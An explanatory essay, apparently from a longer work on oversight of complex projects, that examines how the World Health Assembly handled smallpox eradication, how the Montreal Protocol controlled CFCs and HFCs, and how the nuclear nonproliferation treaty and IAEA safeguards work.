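The smallpox campaign had far more overseers than the Manhattan Project, and they argued in public. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting at which every member state of the World Health Organization (WHO) has one vote, had authority over the campaign. In 1959 the Assembly approved a plan to end the disease by vaccinating most people in every infected country, but gave it almost no money. In 1966 it funded a second plan, which added a system for finding cases. Field workers later prioritized finding cases over mass vaccination, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

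The fullest account is *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), WHO's official history, by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues. Donald Henderson directed the campaign from 1967, and his co-author Isao Arita worked on it from the start, so they were partly judging their own work. They are hard on WHO's senior officials, but they also admit many mistakes of their own.

### Why the disease suited a simple plan

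The chapter *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* explains why smallpox was unusually easy to find and stop. One dose of vaccine gave long protection, and the freeze-dried form survived tropical heat. The rash was so distinctive that villagers could recognize it. Only people with the rash infected others, usually close contacts, and 10 to 14 days passed between one round of cases and the next. A health worker who found a patient therefore had time to isolate that person and vaccinate the people nearby.

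The overseers approved the intensified campaign, which began in 1967, on the plausible but unproven assumption that smallpox had no animal host from which it could return. Eradication would have been impossible otherwise, and an earlier attempt to eradicate yellow fever had failed because that virus turned out to live in animals as well. Researchers tested the assumption as the campaign went on. Arita surveyed 26 institutions that handled large numbers of primates and found five unreported outbreaks of monkeypox, a related virus, but no human infections. Doctors identified the first human cases of monkeypox in 1970. Field studies continued until 1986 and found no animal reservoir of smallpox and no sign that monkeypox could sustain itself by spreading between people.

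Immunity lasted longer than expected. Most infected countries were revaccinating people every three to five years, but later measurements showed that a successful vaccination gave a high level of protection for at least 10 to 20 years. Vaccinators could therefore concentrate on people who had never been vaccinated.

### Two votes

In 1953 WHO's first director-general proposed a global campaign against smallpox, but delegates rejected it as too "vast and complicated". Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed one again in 1958. The Soviet Union had stopped the spread of smallpox in 1936 through compulsory vaccination, and Zhdanov thought the whole world could do the same within ten years. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, date the programme from the 1958 session and describe intense diplomatic negotiations over it. But delegates asked only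 for a study that year, and committed to a campaign in 1959.

The study was simple enough for anyone to follow. About 977 million people lived in infected areas, and vaccinating them at ten cents each would cost $97.7 million. Successfully vaccinating 80 percent of a population within four to five years would end the disease there. The delegates approved the programme unanimously. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history, none of them remarked that WHO planned to spend only about $191,000 on smallpox in 1960. Their resolution set no timetable and did not mention reporting cases or containing outbreaks.

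The delegates also knew very little about how much smallpox there was. Governments reported 77,555 cases for 1959. WHO staff later concluded from surveys of facial scars that countries had probably been reporting only about one case in a hundred. According to the 1977 article *Smallpox eradication*, an estimated 10 to 15 million people caught the disease in 1967.

For several years WHO had only two full-time smallpox employees, a medical officer and a secretary. Most of the spare money went to a malaria eradication campaign that was also failing. The delegates received a report every year and complained more bluntly each time about the lack of progress, until a Soviet delegate said in 1965 that WHO was treating smallpox eradication as a "foster child".

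Marcolino Candau, WHO's director-general, doubted that eradication was possible. He had worked in Brazil and knew that nobody could vaccinate 80 percent of the people scattered through the Amazon. In 1966 he put the question to the Assembly by asking for an extra $2.4 million for smallpox. The Assembly rejected a smaller budget proposed by France and a compromise proposed by the United States. Candau's budget then needed 58 votes and got 60, with 26 against and 12 abstentions, the narrowest margin for a budget in WHO's history.

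The open disagreement was mainly about money. Many rich countries did not want any United Nations agency's budget to grow by more than about 5 or 6 percent a year, whatever the purpose. Many delegates also privately doubted that eradication would work, though they agreed that better control of smallpox would be worthwhile even if eradication failed.

The financial case for the new plan was easy to check. The supplement would cost the United States about $802,000 in the first year, when the country was thought to be spending $20 million a year on routine smallpox vaccination. Later studies estimated that spending at almost $150 million. The supplement would cost Britain about $165,000, and Britain had spent $3.8 million in 1962 and 1963 controlling outbreaks that travellers brought in.

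Other weaknesses were harder for delegates to see. In October 1965 Henderson and Arita, who were drafting the plan, wrote to their division's director that the proposed staff was "far less than adequate". They also questioned relying on voluntary contributions for more than half of the external budget for supplies, because these had so far been negligible. They were right on both points. The plan that reached the Assembly was a compromise between their views and those of senior officials who thought the job was mainly to deliver vaccine.

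### Where the 80 percent came from

Epidemiologists have a standard way of working out how many people must be immune before a disease dies out. Let R0 be the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix evenly, a case will infect only R0 × (1 − p) others. The disease declines when that number is below 1, which means that p must be greater than

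1 − 1/R0

Estimates of R0 for smallpox commonly range from about 3.5 to 6. The last column below accounts for failed vaccinations by assuming a 95 percent success rate, the campaign's minimum standard for first vaccinations.

| R0 | Share of people who must be immune | Share to vaccinate if 95 percent of vaccinations work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 71 percent | 75 percent |
| 5 | 80 percent | 84 percent |
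| 6 | 83 percent | 88 percent |

The plan's target of 80 percent matches the threshold for an R0 of 5 only by coincidence. Nobody had derived it from such a calculation, and the official history calls it arbitrary. The best evidence for it in 1959 was that several countries had got rid of smallpox through mass vaccination. That was a good reason to think vaccination could work, but it didn't show that 80 percent would be enough everywhere.

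India apparently did not eradicate smallpox by the plan its overseers had approved. By the early 1960s, officials had recorded enough vaccinations to cover more than 80 percent of the population in some areas where smallpox continued. In response, a WHO expert committee concluded in 1964 that the target should be 100 percent. But assessments in India had already found that many vaccinations failed, that vaccinators kept revaccinating the same easily reached people, and that some reports were false. If only 70 percent of vaccinations work, vaccinating everybody once leaves 30 percent unprotected, which is too many to stop smallpox spreading even if each case would infect only 3.5 people in a population without immunity. Indian officials therefore needed better vaccine and accurate counts more than a higher target. The committee was the kind of outside check that a lay overseer would want,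 but it misread the failure even though the evidence was available.

Better vaccination would not have been enough in the most crowded countries either. Surveys after 1967 showed that more than three-quarters of people in India, Indonesia and Pakistan were already at least partly immune, from vaccination or past illness. The formula works only if immune and susceptible people are evenly mixed, but the people whom vaccinators missed often lived close together, in remote villages or among migrants and the very poor. Dense populations and travel also helped smallpox spread. Investigators traced the source of 6,227 Indian outbreaks in 1974 and 1975, and 18 percent had come from another state or abroad. In Ethiopia only 2 percent of outbreaks came from outside the region where they occurred. Fenner and colleagues thought that mass vaccination alone would have ended smallpox in South America and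 most of Africa, but not in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan.

### Eastern Nigeria, 1966–67

The alternative was to look for cases and vaccinate the people around them, which epidemiologists call surveillance and containment. An early trial came about partly because vehicles for a mass campaign were late. In November 1966 William Foege and two colleagues from the American Communicable Disease Center (CDC) were training staff in eastern Nigeria while they waited for the vehicles and supplies. Early in December a missionary told them about smallpox in a small village. They borrowed vehicles and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads, and the outbreak stopped within four weeks, after 19 cases.

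They then asked other missionaries, who had their own radio network, to report any further outbreaks. They found two, of 14 and 5 cases, and the team stopped both within three weeks. *Western and Central Africa*, the official history's chapter on the region, describes their surprise at finding so few. Most people in the area had no immunity, yet smallpox had been spreading south for five months without causing a large epidemic.

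Foege's team now concentrated on places with known cases. In each province an official collected weekly reports from clinics and sent them by radio to the regional capital. Most cases were near the northern border, so the team went there first and vaccinated 46,500 people around one town within a week. By May 1967 it had documented 754 cases and 180 deaths. The region seceded from Nigeria at the end of that month, and travel became difficult, but the team ran one last campaign around the capital in June. By then transmission appeared to have ended. The team had vaccinated about 750,000 of 12 million people, or 6 percent.

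This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because containment reduces the number of people each case infects without making the whole population immune. If R0 is 5 and half the population is immune, each case would infect 2.5 others. If health workers prevent more than 60 percent of those infections, each case will infect fewer than one other person and the outbreak will die out. They can do that by vaccinating a few hundred people if they find the patient soon enough.

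War soon stopped the work in eastern Nigeria. Medical workers who returned during the war investigated suspected cases and sent specimens to WHO's laboratories, which found no smallpox virus in any of them. This suggests that the result was not just a chance lull in cases.

In June 1968 Foege proposed that the other infected countries of western and central Africa prioritize finding and containing outbreaks. He wanted to start in September and October, when smallpox was at its seasonal low and there were the fewest chains of infection to break. All the countries except Nigeria agreed. Recorded cases rose at first, from 197 in August to 289 in September, because health workers were finding unreported patients. Recorded cases fell to 140 in December, and the region's last known case occurred in May 1970.

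It is hard to say how much of this was due to the new priorities. Cases were already falling before the change, and teams across the region gave 33 million vaccinations in 1969 and 22 million in 1970. Eastern Nigeria is better evidence for containment, because so few people there were vaccinated.

### India and the end of the disease

Containment spread slowly, even after it had worked. A. R. Rao used it to stop smallpox in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1968, but failed to persuade other states to do the same. From 1969, WHO's smallpox staff recommended giving it priority everywhere. In 1972 they proposed stopping mass vaccination altogether, which they knew was too extreme, because they thought nothing milder would change national policies. Some of their field advisers took the message too literally, and in Somalia in 1977 they objected to mass vaccination whatever the local need.

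India adopted the method nationally in 1973. Its health officials had often hidden cases, because a case suggested that their vaccination work had been poor. The new plan sent more than 120,000 health workers to look for smallpox in every village, and later in every house. After the first search, supervisors reported that they had covered 90 percent of villages. Separate teams checked and found the true figure was less than half, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. Even so, the search had uncovered thousands of unreported cases. After each later search, independent assessors visited a sample of places, and workers had to repeat the search where they had missed too many villages. India recorded about 188,000 cases in 1974, partly because the searches were so much better, and its last case in May 1975.

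The last person to catch smallpox naturally was an unvaccinated hospital employee in Somalia, in October 1977. Teams searched for further cases for two more years. An international commission confirmed in December 1979 that the disease was gone, and the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in May 1980.

The planners had told the Assembly in 1966 that the intensified campaign would cost $180 million, including $48.5 million in international aid. It cost about $300 million, including $98 million from international sources, though the estimate had not allowed for inflation. The Manhattan Project's estimate was much further off. The international contribution to the smallpox campaign was less than the United States had been spending on routine smallpox vaccination each year.

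### What eradication left behind

Janet Parker, the last person to die of smallpox, caught it in Birmingham, England, nearly a year after the last natural case. She was a medical photographer who worked above a university laboratory that kept the virus, and she died in September 1978. Her mother caught the disease and survived. Investigators never determined how the virus reached Parker.

Over the next few years other laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up, until only one in the United States and one in Russia officially held the virus. The Assembly intended to have these stocks destroyed in 1999 but changed its mind. In 2005 it kept them for research and considered letting scientists alter fragments of the virus to test drugs (Tanne, *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*, 2005). Two years later it banned genetic engineering of the virus and put off a decision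 on destruction until after a review in 2010 (Lim, *WHA Agrees on "Major Review" of Smallpox Virus Research*, 2007). It put off the decision again after that review, and both countries have kept their stocks.

The danger from these samples has grown because eradication removed the reason to vaccinate. Most people born since the 1970s have no immunity to a disease that killed between a quarter and a third of those it infected. WHO began building an emergency vaccine reserve, and CIDRAP News' *WHO smallpox vaccine reserve gains support* (2005) reported 2.5 million doses in Geneva and 31 million more pledged by governments. That would be enough to contain an outbreak caught early, but not for mass vaccination. The vaccine had also protected people against monkeypox, now called mpox, which has spread between people on several continents since 2022. Field studies in the 1970s and 1980s had given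 no reason to expect this spread, and the loss of smallpox immunity is one likely cause.

The resolutions of 1958 and 1959 treated the end of vaccination only as a saving. Neither mentioned that people would lose their protection or that laboratories would still have the virus. These are the clearest gaps in what the overseers considered, though they would hardly have justified letting smallpox continue.

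### What the overseers had approved

Smallpox was not eradicated by the 1959 plan. Its target was arbitrary, and vaccination alone could not have eliminated the disease in the most crowded parts of Asia. The 1966 plan is a closer match. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, dates the change of strategy to 1968, but Henderson and Arita had already included surveillance and containment in the document that delegates voted on, and the field workers changed which part came first.

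The delegates had also approved a way to find out if the method was wrong. Henderson and Arita wrote that a programme had failed as long as smallpox was still spreading, no matter how many people it had vaccinated. They added that "an outbreak, however small, demands a full critical review" and suitable changes. They set general principles and left each country to work out the details. Before the African campaign began, CDC staff warned that recorded cases might rise in the first year as reporting improved, so that officials would not mistake better counting for failure.

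Evidence from the field went back to the overseers. The Assembly stressed surveillance in resolutions of 1968 and 1969, and in 1970 it endorsed a request that every country investigate and contain each reported outbreak at once. Most delegates were equipped to judge this for themselves. An analysis of the 1967 Assembly found that 80 percent of delegates represented health ministries, and several had run vaccination campaigns at home. They relied much less on trust than the American congressmen who had funded the atomic bomb.

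The overseers understood the goal and why vaccination could stop the disease, but they did not know at first which way of using it would work in Bihar or Bangladesh. They could proceed without knowing because a failed vaccination campaign left smallpox no harder to eradicate than before. A great many people died because of the years lost between 1959 and 1967, but the overseers could still try again.

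## How could governments agree to protect the ozone layer before the science was settled?

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, nobody had yet proved that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had thinned the ozone layer anywhere. Governments had good reason not to wait for proof, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and no one had a practical way to remove them. They could not fail and start over, as smallpox campaigners could.

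### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they were stable and did not burn, poison anyone or dissolve in rain.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where all this gas eventually went. They argued in the journal *Nature* that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so the molecules drift upwards intact until they reach ultraviolet light strong enough to split them. This frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

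Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then passes it to a loose oxygen atom. Because this leaves the chlorine unchanged, as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that leaves the stratosphere. This is how a gas that made up less than one part per billion of the air could do so much harm. Within a few years, researchers had measured the reactions in laboratories and found both CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere.

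### What nobody knew in 1987

The chemists were much less sure how much ozone would disappear. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16.5 percent would eventually be lost. By 1984 new measurements of reaction rates had changed the models, and its estimate was only 2 to 4 percent. When governments signed the agreement, no one had established that ozone was declining worldwide. A panel of scientists organized by NASA reported the first convincing evidence six months later, in March 1988.

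The Antarctic ozone hole was more alarming and even harder to explain. In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s. According to the essay *Lessons from Ozone*, the readings were so low that the team at first suspected its instruments. NASA satellites had recorded the same drop, but software had flagged the low values as errors. None of the models had predicted a hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, and others blamed a change in winds that brought up ozone-poor air. Still others blamed nitrogen compounds produced by a peak in solar activity.

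NASA sent a converted spy plane into the Antarctic ozone hole in August and September 1987 to find out what was causing it. On 16 September, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the plane's instruments recorded chlorine monoxide rising steeply just where ozone fell. NASA released its preliminary findings two weeks later.

Scientists now understand why ozone loss is worst over Antarctica. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, a ring of strong winds traps very cold air over the continent in winter, and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles convert harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which destroy ozone when the sun returns in spring.

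Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates did not discuss the ozone hole and relied on the global models. News of the hole probably affected them anyway, but their formal case did not depend on it, because they relied on laboratory chemistry and on measurements showing that CFCs were building up.

### Checking the need for deep cuts

A delegate who knew no chemistry could still check how large the cuts had to be. Let C be the amount of a gas in the air, E the amount emitted each year and T the gas's average lifetime in years. Natural processes remove about 1/T of the gas each year, so the amount changes at the rate

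dC/dt = E − C/T

If emissions stay constant, the gas keeps accumulating until removal catches up with emissions. This happens when the amount in the air equals annual emissions multiplied by the gas's average lifetime in years (C = E × T). For a gas that lasts a century, reaching that point takes a very long time. Freezing emissions therefore does not stop the amount in the air from rising, just as a bath keeps filling when a steady tap runs faster than the drain.

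In the late 1980s the amounts of the two main CFCs were growing by about 4 percent a year. In its first report, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) listed lifetimes of 65 years for CFC-11, used mainly in foam, and 130 years for CFC-12, used mainly in refrigeration. The air was therefore losing 1/130 of its CFC-12 each year, or 0.77 percent. Since the total still grew by 4 percent, emissions must have equalled 4.77 percent of what was already there. To stop the growth, governments had to bring emissions down from 4.77 percent to 0.77 percent, a cut of 84 percent. The same sum gives 72 percent for CFC-11. In general, if g is the yearly growth rate, the required cut is

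gT / (1 + gT)

The IPCC estimated that emissions would have to be cut by 70 to 75 percent for CFC-11 and 75 to 85 percent for CFC-12. The match between the two calculations confirms little more than the arithmetic, because both start from the same measurements. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact lifetimes of the gases. Scientists now think the lifetimes are closer to 50 years for CFC-11 and 100 years for CFC-12, which would still require cuts of about 67 and 80 percent.

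The table shows how much of each gas would be in the air 50 years later, compared with the amount at the start, if emissions changed immediately and then stayed constant.

| Emissions | CFC-11 after 50 years | CFC-12 after 50 years | CFC-12 in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2.4 times | 2.7 times | 6.2 times |
| Cut by half | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 3.1 times |
| Cut by 85 percent | 0.75 times | 0.98 times | 0.93 times |
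| Stopped | 0.46 times | 0.68 times | None |

The model treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box and leaves out the CFCs already inside refrigerators and foam, which leak out for years after production ends. It also does not calculate how much ozone a given amount of chlorine will destroy. Delegates had to rely on atmospheric chemists for that, about 150 of whom had worked on an international assessment published in 1986. In April 1987, modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare the likely effects of different cuts in CFCs.

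### A treaty designed to be changed

The cuts in the 1987 treaty were too small. American negotiators first asked for a reduction of about 95 percent, while the European Community, whose companies exported a lot of CFCs, wanted little more than a cap on production. They compromised on a freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, a 20 percent cut from 1993 and a 50 percent cut from 1998. Developing countries that used very few CFCs had ten more years to comply. John Hoffman and Michael Gibbs calculated for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1988 that chlorine in the atmosphere would roughly triple by 2075 even if every country took part.

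Anyone who had done the sum above could have seen this before signing. The decision is defensible because the delegates also agreed on how they would revise it. Beginning in 1990, panels of experts had to review the science, environmental effects, available technology and costs at least every four years. Governments would then decide whether to tighten the limits.

In most treaties, a change binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The Montreal negotiators allowed a faster process for chemicals already on the list. If governments could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption could adopt an *adjustment* to the schedule. Six months after formal notice, the adjustment would bind every member, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment and ratification.

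Governments used both routes almost immediately. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The overseers had approved a clearly inadequate first step and a way to find out what the next one should be. The World Health Assembly did something similar for smallpox in 1966, but its delegates could not impose a new strategy on a country that disagreed.

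The negotiators also had to deal with countries that might stay out and sell CFCs to everyone else. Members could not import CFCs from non-members and, after a few years, could not export to them or buy certain products containing CFCs from them. These rules made staying out more expensive with every country that joined.

This was not enough for China and India, which expected demand for refrigerators to grow quickly and pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. In London, rich countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Lessons from Ozone* gives the Fund more credit than any other part of the treaty, and the timing supports that for China and India. By 2023 the Fund had paid out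 more than $4 billion. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier budgets.

### DuPont and the substitutes

Five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States. The largest, DuPont, made about half of US output and roughly a quarter of the world's. Negotiators therefore needed to change the plans of only a few firms, but those firms could have done a lot to obstruct them.

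At first, manufacturers paid for rival research and warned Congress of huge job losses. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed they were dangerous, though *Lessons from Ozone* suggests the company probably never expected to have to keep that promise. But in September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits, after its own scientists found that steady growth in emissions would eventually deplete the ozone layer.

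By Goldman's test of a second opinion, that concession counted for more than another endorsement from an environmental group, because DuPont had a strong reason to look for mistakes in the theory. It also had commercial reasons to change sides. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, at low margins, and the company was well placed to sell whatever replaced them. An international treaty, unlike a law passed only in the United States, would also bind its foreign competitors.

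Events in March 1988 suggest that the evidence mattered too. Early that month DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request to stop producing CFCs. On 15 March the NASA panel reported that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Its commercial position had barely changed in those three weeks, though its managers may also have concluded that stricter rules were now inevitable.

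*Lessons from Ozone* describes CFC substitutes going from "technically impossible" to straightforward once the treaty existed. The obstacle had been largely economic. DuPont had studied alternatives in the 1970s and stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Some users did not need a new gas. In January 1988 AT&T announced that a cleaner made from citrus oil could replace much of the CFC-113 it used on circuit boards. People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas kept their food cold, so governments could ban CFCs without asking anyone to give up what they used them for. It is far from clear that AI has a comparable substitute.

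When the delegates signed, they did not know exactly which substitutes would work or how much these would cost. The delayed cuts gave companies time to find out, and the technical panels could report on progress before governments set stricter limits.

### What happened to the ozone layer

Governments have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The amount in the air has fallen slowly, as the box model implies. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole appeared.

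The amount of chlorine in the air is a better sign of whether the treaty is working than the size of the hole in any one year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency. An overseer who looked only at the hole might have relaxed in 2025 or panicked in 2026. That year's hole was large because unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept a larger area cold enough for ozone destruction. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger still if levels of ozone-destroying chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

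In 2009, Newman and colleagues modelled a world with no controls on ozone-depleting substances. With emissions growing by 3 percent a year, the modelled world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. This probably overstates what the Protocol itself achieved, because some countries had already banned CFC spray cans in the 1970s and others would surely have acted once the losses became obvious. Acting at that point would have been very late, however, because the gases last 50 or 100 years.

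The 2022 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, one of the treaty's regular reviews, projected that if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next edition is out and the full report will follow at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

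Those dates may slip because of an old exemption. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because governments assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that the real leakage is higher and is slowing the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), this leakage and spacecraft debris could together delay the recovery by up to a decade. The governments that accepted the exemption relied on a specific, testable number, and scientists found the mistake by measuring the air, but only decades later, and governments have yet to correct it.

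### Substitutes that warm the climate

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. *Lessons from Ozone* describes this as trading one problem for another. That is a little unfair, because CFCs also trap heat, and the most common ones trap more of it per ton than the HFCs that replaced them. The switch helped the climate at first, but HFCs became a problem later, as more people bought air conditioners and HFC use grew by 10 to 15 percent a year.

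Experts could have told the overseers about this harm early on. Scientists had known since 1975 that CFCs warm the climate, and the IPCC's 1990 report included warming estimates for the main HFC. But governments had written the Protocol to protect ozone, and HFCs don't deplete it.

The repair was slow because HFCs were not on the treaty's list, so the treaty had to be amended. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the amendment's tenth anniversary, describes seven years of negotiation that ended after an all-night session in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Rich countries agreed to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries agreed to cut them by 80 percent by 2045. A smaller group of developing countries has until 2047 to reach 85 percent. So far 175 of the Protocol's 198 members have ratified the amendment, and world production and consumption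 of HFCs peaked in 2023.

The Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent emissions of more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 assessment estimated the warming avoided by 2100 at between 0.3 and 0.5°C. Most of that benefit is still a projection. Governments corrected the side effect with the same kind of cuts and the same Fund they had used for CFCs, but the amendment came almost thirty years after the first treaty.

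### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, apart from small exemptions. The gas still leaked from old foam and equipment, but the amount in the air should have been falling faster each year as those sources ran down. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

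The basic method is the box model turned around:

E = dC/dt + C/T

Anyone who can measure how much of a gas is in the air, and how fast that is changing, can estimate total emissions without asking governments what their factories produce. Montzka's group used more detailed models to account for shifts in atmospheric circulation, which can also slow the decline in the amount of gas measured. The calculation gives only a world total, so it does not show which country is responsible.

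Tracing the emissions to their source required monitoring stations downwind. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already contacted Chinese foam manufacturers in 2018, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better.

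Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and shut down illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Scientists could use the same measurements to verify compliance and to check the plan itself. But it still took them about five years to notice the violation, and they never located the source of the rest of the increase.

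The monitoring has not improved enough since then. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery. In November 2026 governments discussed another mismatch, between the reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas. They asked scientists for more analysis but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few, mostly in the Global South.

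## What was the nonproliferation regime meant to do, and how well has it worked?

The nonproliferation regime depends on cooperation from the governments it monitors, and some of them have deceived inspectors for years. Inspectors usually need someone to let them into the building, because a few kilograms of uranium in a vault give almost no outward sign. Atmospheric scientists, by contrast, could detect illegal CFC production by sampling the air in another country.

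### The bargain of 1968

The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed, and by the end of 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about most things, but neither wanted more countries to get the bomb. In August 1967 their negotiators presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments began signing in July 1968.

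The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire them, and accept IAEA inspections to show that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

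The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls this a "grand bargain" in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The promise not to make a bomb is much more precise than the promise to disarm. A state that makes a bomb has plainly broken the first promise, and inspectors look for signs of it. The disarmament promise has no deadline and no inspectors, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. India refused to sign, partly because it objected to this inequality. Other governments signed but limited the treaty to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

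### Why inspectors count uranium and plutonium

The regime rests on an idea that any legislator can understand. A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which occurs in nature in useful amounts. Both take large, specialised plants to make, and both can be weighed. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80 percent of its money on the plants that made these materials and about 4 percent on the laboratory that designed the bombs. Whoever controls the materials can therefore largely ignore what physicists know. Many proposals for controlling AI apply the same reasoning to advanced chips.

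Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers usually want about 90 percent. These numbers suggest that reactor fuel is a long way from a bomb, but most of the effort goes into the early stages, when plants have to remove the largest amount of unwanted uranium. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. For uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235, define

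V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

The work needed to split a quantity F of feed into P of product and W of waste is then

P × V(x in product) + W × V(x in waste) − F × V(x in feed)

The table applies this to a plant that starts with natural uranium, leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste and reuses the leftovers from the later stages.

| Enrichment reached | Share of the work towards 90 percent already done |
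|---|---|
| 4 percent | 74 percent |
| 20 percent | 92 percent |
| 60 percent | 98 percent |

A country with a large stock of civil reactor fuel has therefore done about three-quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking any promise. The negotiators of the 1968 treaty did not settle how much of this work a member may do, and governments still disagree about where peaceful use ends.

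### How safeguards work

*Safeguards* is the IAEA's word for the accounting, inspections and monitoring that it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A government begins by declaring all its nuclear material and describing the design of every plant that handles it. Operators divide each plant into areas and keep accounts for each one, much as a shop keeps a stock ledger. At the end of a period they calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

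opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves anything between visits.

The IAEA decides how intensively to inspect using a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent.

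Inspectors must also arrive in time. The IAEA estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into bomb components if it had already built and tested everything else. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match this estimate. The last column below gives the agency's traditional goals for detection time, which it may relax for countries that have given it wider access.

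| Material | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

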